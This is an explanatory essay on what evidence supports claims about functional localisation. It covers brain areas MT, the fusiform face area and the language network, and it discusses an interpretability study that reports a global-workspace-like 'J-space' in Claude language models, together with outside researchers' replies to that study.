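The strength of the second test's evidence therefore depends on the ratio P(second | H, first) / P(second | R, first), calculated among components that have already passed the first. Tests often share an artefact only partly. If 80% of the remaining meaning sets and 50% of the remaining word sets passed the second test, the ratio would be 1.6 and the probability would rise to about 0.62.

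On the same numbers, a set that failed the first test would have had a probability of only 4/68, or about 0.06. Passing could raise the probability to 0.5 because failing would have lowered it. A procedure therefore counts as a test only if the researcher can name a result that would have reduced their confidence.

The ratio also depends on the rival hypothesis, so a result is independent evidence only relative to particular rivals. For example, the language units' weaker response to scrambled words counts against the idea that they only track common words. It hardly counts against the idea that they respond more when the next word is easy to predict, because scrambling makes words harder to predict.

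### The conditions

Each of the errors in earlier sections pushes the ratio towards 1 or makes a researcher misjudge it. Excluding them gives a list of conditions:

| Condition | Error it excludes |
|---|---|
| Fresh data | The researcher chose the component partly for its noise, so the effect looks too large |
| A property that the selection rule doesn't entail | The result was bound to occur |
| Rival mechanisms that predict different results | The result fits several explanations equally well |
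| A search of the rest of the system | Other components respond or contribute in the same way |
| Matched controls and an untrained baseline | Removing any similar component would do as much harm, or the system would show the effect without having learned anything |
| Agreement with criteria other than function | The component is only a grouping that the contrast created |
| Success in new tasks | The function depends on the task that the researcher used to find it |

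The conditions depend on the claim. To describe a component's response profile, a researcher needs fresh data, and to claim that the component is special, they must also search the rest of the system. A claim about causal contribution also requires matched controls. A claim about computation requires comparing rival mechanisms that make different predictions, because a head that met every other condition for continuing repeated sequences could still do so in any of several ways.

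The number of conditions a study meets is a poor measure of its evidence, because the same artefact can affect several tests. For instance, a unit that only tracks common words would pass both a test on fresh data and a test with a new reading task. Agreement with a criterion other than function is therefore especially valuable. A stain that shows the insulation around nerve fibres involves no words or pictures, so a flaw in the stimuli can't affect it.

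### Visual area MT

MT is probably the clearest case of a region that meets most of these conditions. Two groups described it in 1971. John Allman and Jon Kaas mapped how the visual field is laid out in part of the owl monkey's temporal lobe. Ronald Dubner and Semir Zeki recorded from a macaque brain region they had picked out by its anatomy, and found cells that responded to movement in particular directions. The anatomical criterion did not guarantee this result, because tissue with the same connections could have responded to colour or shape.

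In 1981 David Van Essen, John Maunsell and John Bixby brought four criteria together:

- **Function:** most of its cells respond to some directions of motion more than others.
- **Architecture:** it contains an unusually large amount of myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres.
- **Connections:** it receives direct input from the primary visual cortex, V1.
- **Topography:** it contains a map of the opposite half of the visual field.

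These criteria mark out much the same tissue. If MT were just an area researchers had outlined around cells that respond to motion, there would be little reason to expect the amount of myelin to change at the same boundary.

In people, the usual localiser for MT compares moving patterns with stationary ones, but the region it finds also includes a neighbouring area called MST. In 2002 Alexander Huk and colleagues separated the two by showing motion on one side of the visual field at a time. MST responds to motion on either side, while MT responds mainly to motion on the opposite side of the visual field and has a clearer map of that side.

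In 1988 William Newsome and Edmond Paré tested MT's causal contribution by destroying cells there in monkeys with a chemical injection. The monkeys then needed many more dots to move together before they could judge the direction of motion. They could still detect faint patterns about as well as before, which rules out a general loss of vision. They recovered much of the ability to judge direction within weeks, so other tissue can apparently take over part of MT's role.

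Stimulation provided even better evidence. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and Newsome passed a small current through groups of MT cells that preferred the same direction, while monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The current biased the monkeys towards the direction that those cells preferred. If it had merely distracted them, they would have made more mistakes without favouring that direction. In 1998 Gregory DeAngelis and colleagues used the same method to bias judgements of depth. This fits Barack's point that the area signals both motion and depth.

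The evidence on MT therefore supports the second claim on the ladder, causal contribution, for both motion and depth. The evidence about what MT computes is good but incomplete. Anthony Movshon and Newsome reported in 1996 that the V1 cells that send signals to MT already prefer particular directions, so the usual label, "MT detects motion", misdescribes what MT adds. MT seems to contribute partly by combining motion signals. When two striped patterns slide over each other in different directions, people often see a single pattern moving in a third direction. Some MT cells respond to that third direction, while the V1 cells that feed them respond to the separate stripes. Researchers have proposed several models of how the MT cells do this.

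### The fusiform face area

In 2006 Saxe and colleagues acknowledged that most of the cortex lacked a clear anatomical marker. Researchers have since found some for the face area. Kevin Weiner and colleagues found that one of its parts lies predictably close to the front end of a shallow groove in the fusiform gyrus. In 2012 Zeynep Saygin and colleagues used scans of nerve fibres to predict how strongly each voxel in the fusiform gyrus would respond to faces. They fitted the prediction in one group of people and tested it in others, where it was more accurate than a group-average map of face responses. The fibre scans involved no faces. If the localiser had picked out an arbitrary set of voxels, their connections should not have predicted which ones they were.

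Monkeys raised without seeing faces provide something like an untrained baseline. In 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that such monkeys did not develop the usual face-selective patches, although they had patches for other categories. The structure of the visual system alone might have produced some response to faces, but normal patches evidently require experience.

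These results support the claim that the face area is more than an artefact of the contrast, but they don't show that people use it to see faces. Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, tested whether they do in one patient who had electrodes on the surface of the right temporal lobe for medical reasons. They located two face-selective sites with fMRI, confirmed them with recordings from the electrodes, and stimulated the sites electrically. Real faces then looked distorted to the patient.

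In control tests by Parvizi and colleagues, objects other than faces looked normal during stimulation, which counts against a general disturbance of vision. Faces looked normal during sham stimulation, even though the patient might have expected an effect, and during stimulation of a nearby pair of electrodes that was not face-selective. However, stimulating the face-selective sites caused no significant difficulty in naming pictures of famous people. The sites therefore affect how a face looks, but the experiment gives no evidence that they are necessary for recognising whose face it is.

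Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) used stimulation to answer another objection, which is that a face-selective region might also help people see other things, such as objects, because its activity patterns often carry information about them. When the researchers stimulated face-selective sites in another patient, he saw an illusory face on top of whatever he was looking at, but the object otherwise looked the same. So information about objects can be present in the region without noticeably affecting how they look.

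A selective response does not guarantee a causal contribution, though. Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues (2014), in *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus*, studied ten patients, five with electrodes on the left and five on the right, and found face-selective sites on both sides. Stimulating those on the right changed how faces looked, while stimulating those on the left caused other visual effects, such as flashes of light. The left-side results refute the assumption that every face-selective site contributes to seeing faces.

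Evidence from brain damage is harder to interpret. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after damage that includes the fusiform gyrus, but Rangarajan and colleagues note that such damage often extends to other tissue and the underlying fibres. A patient known as P.S. can't recognise faces normally, yet scans found a face-selective region in the usual part of her right fusiform gyrus. Her damage includes a region further back that normally also responds to faces. The fusiform region's response is therefore not enough for normal recognition without the rest of the system.

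The evidence supports the claim that the face area, at least on the right side, contributes causally to how faces look, although much of it comes from a few patients' descriptions of what they saw. It doesn't settle what the area computes. Supporters of the expertise view can point out that nearly everybody is an expert on faces, so a region for expert recognition might also produce illusory faces when stimulated. The evidence is therefore much more likely if the area is specialised for faces than if it responds without contributing anything, but about as likely if the area is specialised for expert recognition.

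### The language network

Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, review the evidence on the brain's language areas and conclude that they are strongly interconnected, work in the same way whatever the form of input or output, matter causally for language, and are selective for it. Selecting areas by a contrast between written sentences and non-words does not guarantee that they have any of these properties.

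Connectivity is the evidence that depends least on the contrast. EvLab found that a similar network emerges in people at rest. Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Potential language-specific brain network identified* reports that a study by Cory Shain and Fedorenko also found this while people did a puzzle or listened to music. In a statement quoted in Nautilus' *We May Have Finally Identified the Brain's Language Network*, Shain said they had tried to "set aside our preconceptions about what language is". They largely succeeded in determining which tissue belongs together, but they couldn't name the language network this way, because identifying it requires comparing the resulting networks with responses to language.

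Greta Tuckute and colleagues found further evidence that the parts depend on one another in a woman born without a left temporal lobe. Her language was normal, and her language areas were on the right. Her left frontal lobe was intact but showed no sign of the usual language areas. She is only one person, but one would expect this result if the frontal areas need the temporal ones to develop, and not if each area develops separately.

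Surgeons have long tested the causal contribution of this tissue. In 1989 George Ojemann and colleagues reported stimulating the left hemispheres of 117 patients while they named objects. Stimulation usually disrupted naming only in a few patches of 1 to 2 square centimetres, often one in the frontal lobe and one or more further back. The positions of these patches varied considerably between patients, which supports mapping each person separately. This evidence doesn't depend on a contrast between sentences and non-words. But object naming also involves recognising a picture, and it doesn't require combining words into sentences.

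Strokes provide evidence on selectivity. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe language loss after extensive damage to the left hemisphere. The men had trouble telling who did what to whom in sentences where the roles could be reversed, but they could do arithmetic, even when the order of the numbers or the placement of brackets changed the answer. If arithmetic depended on the damaged language areas, they should have failed at it.

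This evidence supports a causal contribution to language and makes it unlikely that the same tissue is necessary for everything people do with words. It is less precise about the exact voxels the localiser selects, because neither strokes nor most surgical tests follow their borders. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev are more cautious about what the network computes, saying that it "plausibly" stores knowledge of language. The network's boundary is also disputed. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) replied that language is widely distributed throughout the brain, and Fedorenko and her colleagues answered them. The two positions are partly compatible, because a network can be selective for language without carrying out all the processing that language requires.

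### A workspace in a language model

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, holds that the brain has many specialised processors and a shared workspace. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters the workspace, where many processors can use it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

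The components here are directions, which are patterns of values spread over all the units in a layer. Gurnee and colleagues chose them by their effect on the model's output. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the model's list of numbers at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how a small change in the list would alter the final layer. They averaged it over 1,000 prompts, then combined it with the step that turns the final layer into a score for each possible token. The result is one direction for each token. Pushing the model's activity along the "spider" direction makes it more likely, on average, to write "spider" at some point. The "J-space" is whatever activity a few of these directions can account for, typically no more than 25 at once.

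This is functional localisation with a causal criterion, and some of its results were close to guaranteed:

| Property | Does the selection rule guarantee it? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the direction changes what the model reports | Largely | A swapped-in item reached the top five answers in 88% of trials |
| The model can hold a concept there on request | No | The concept appeared in many trials with an instruction and almost none without |
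| Unspoken steps of reasoning pass through it | No | Swapping a step changed the answer in 54% to 70% of trials, depending on the model |
| Many operations can use the same direction | No | Swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength |
| Routine processing doesn't depend on it | No | Swapping a language or a character count left routine writing unchanged |
| Later layers amplify it | Perhaps partly | Amplification was about ten times that of random directions |

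The first row hardly distinguishes a workspace from a collection of directions that promote words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expected a relationship with verbal report "by construction", but they also argue that the J-space is privileged for report. They split each concept's pattern of activity into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. However, they had already removed the directions that promote the relevant words from the remainder, so almost any hypothesis would predict that swapping it has a weak effect on those words.

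When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to think about citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared in the J-space. But they found that merely mentioning a concept could have almost as large an effect, so this result may reflect the mention rather than the instruction. They got stronger evidence about instructions by asking the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying. "Nine" appeared first and "seven" in later layers, which priming can't explain because neither was in the prompt.

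### Reasoning through the J-space

The experiments on reasoning come closest to meeting the conditions. In one, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The "spider" direction was active in the middle layers, although the word never appeared. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They had chosen the "ant" direction because it promotes the word "ant", which does not guarantee that the swap will produce a 6.

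A rival explanation is that the "ant" direction already contains some of the "6" direction, perhaps because the two words are associated. If so, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should start to work at the same depth in the model. But swapping the animals, or the equivalent step in other prompts, took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier, which favours a separate intermediate step.

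*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) collects replies that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tried to repeat the main experiments on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Some worked, including those on translation and, more weakly, on verbal report. Experiments on planning a rhyme and on arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to errors in the replication or to a weaker model. In questions that required two facts, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the rival explanation of overlapping directions remains open for Qwen. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included closely related pairs such as France and Paris. He still finds the overall evidence for a store of intermediate values convincing.

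Tests of routine processing are informative because the same information was available in every condition. Claude was given 11 passages with lines of roughly constant width. When it continued a passage, it broke the lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. Numbers did appear when it was asked how many characters a line had. Swapping the directions for the forties with those for the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65. When Claude was asked only for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed "F" to "S". The swap did not move the line breaks. If the directions only pushed the model to say certain words, there would be no obvious reason for the first letter to change.

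Removing the ten most active directions at each token had a similarly uneven effect. Performance hardly dropped on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, but it fell to near zero on questions that required two steps under the heaviest removal. One control was to remove random directions, which has the same weaknesses as random controls elsewhere. The contrast between tasks is better evidence than this control, because general damage would normally harm both kinds of task. But this is only a single dissociation, and difficult tasks may be more fragile.

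### What may follow from the choice of directions

In another commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long question the evidence that the J-space broadcasts information widely. Gurnee and colleagues found that later layers amplify J-space directions much more than other directions, and that certain attention heads pass them between tokens. Butlin and his co-authors reply that a method which selects directions for their effect on future output should be expected to find ones with large effects inside the model, even if those directions share no mechanism.

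This is a causal form of circularity by selection, and fresh data would not remove it. Gurnee and colleagues compared the heads with those for a randomly rotated copy of the directions, which keeps the angles between them. That rules out an explanation based on geometry alone, but the rotated directions were not chosen for their influence. A better control would use directions that have an equally large average effect on the final layer but don't correspond to words. If later layers amplified those just as strongly, amplification would not be evidence for a workspace.

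Their experiment on ambiguous input avoids the problem by measuring something without the lens. They blended the inputs for two country names in varying proportions, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the activity had moved from the pattern for one country, scored 0, to the pattern for the other, scored 1. Only the scores at the two ends were guaranteed. In early layers, the score changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, close to the start of the workspace as identified with the lens, it jumped from near 0 to near 1 as the proportions changed.

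The agreement between the two measurements is good evidence that something changes at that depth. It is weaker evidence for a workspace, because other researchers have found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models, and many networks that sort inputs into categories might develop them. Dehaene and Naccache developed the neural version of the theory, in which information enters the workspace through a sudden, all-or-none change called ignition. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they had asked for a test of this sort. They regard the new result as a sign of limited capacity but say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

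Dehaene and Naccache begin their list of similarities between the J-space and the human workspace with reportability, which they describe as "the very thing the J-space was built to capture". That similarity should count as only weak evidence that the model has a workspace, because Gurnee and colleagues would have found reportable directions with or without one. Most of the evidence comes from later items on the list, such as the use of one direction by many operations.

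An untrained baseline would help show how much of the structure comes from learning. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space in a model that had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. The J-space therefore doesn't come from assistant training alone, but they don't know how early in text-prediction training it emerges.

Butlin and his co-authors distinguish three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the model has some representations it can report and reason with flexibly. The next is that these representations form a single, integrated stream, and the strongest is that this stream works as global workspace theory describes. They find strong support for the first claim, suggestive evidence for the second, and important gaps in the evidence for the third, since nobody has shown that the model has separate modules for a workspace to connect.

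On the ladder of claims, the evidence about the J-space supports causal contribution to multi-step reasoning in the Claude models, with mixed results in Qwen. It gives only limited support for claims about computation. In the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for instance, 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top in that order across successive layers. This shows which intermediate values the model used and roughly when, but not how it added or multiplied. Gurnee and colleagues also say they have not identified the mechanism that brings information into the J-space, which any full account of a workspace would have to explain.
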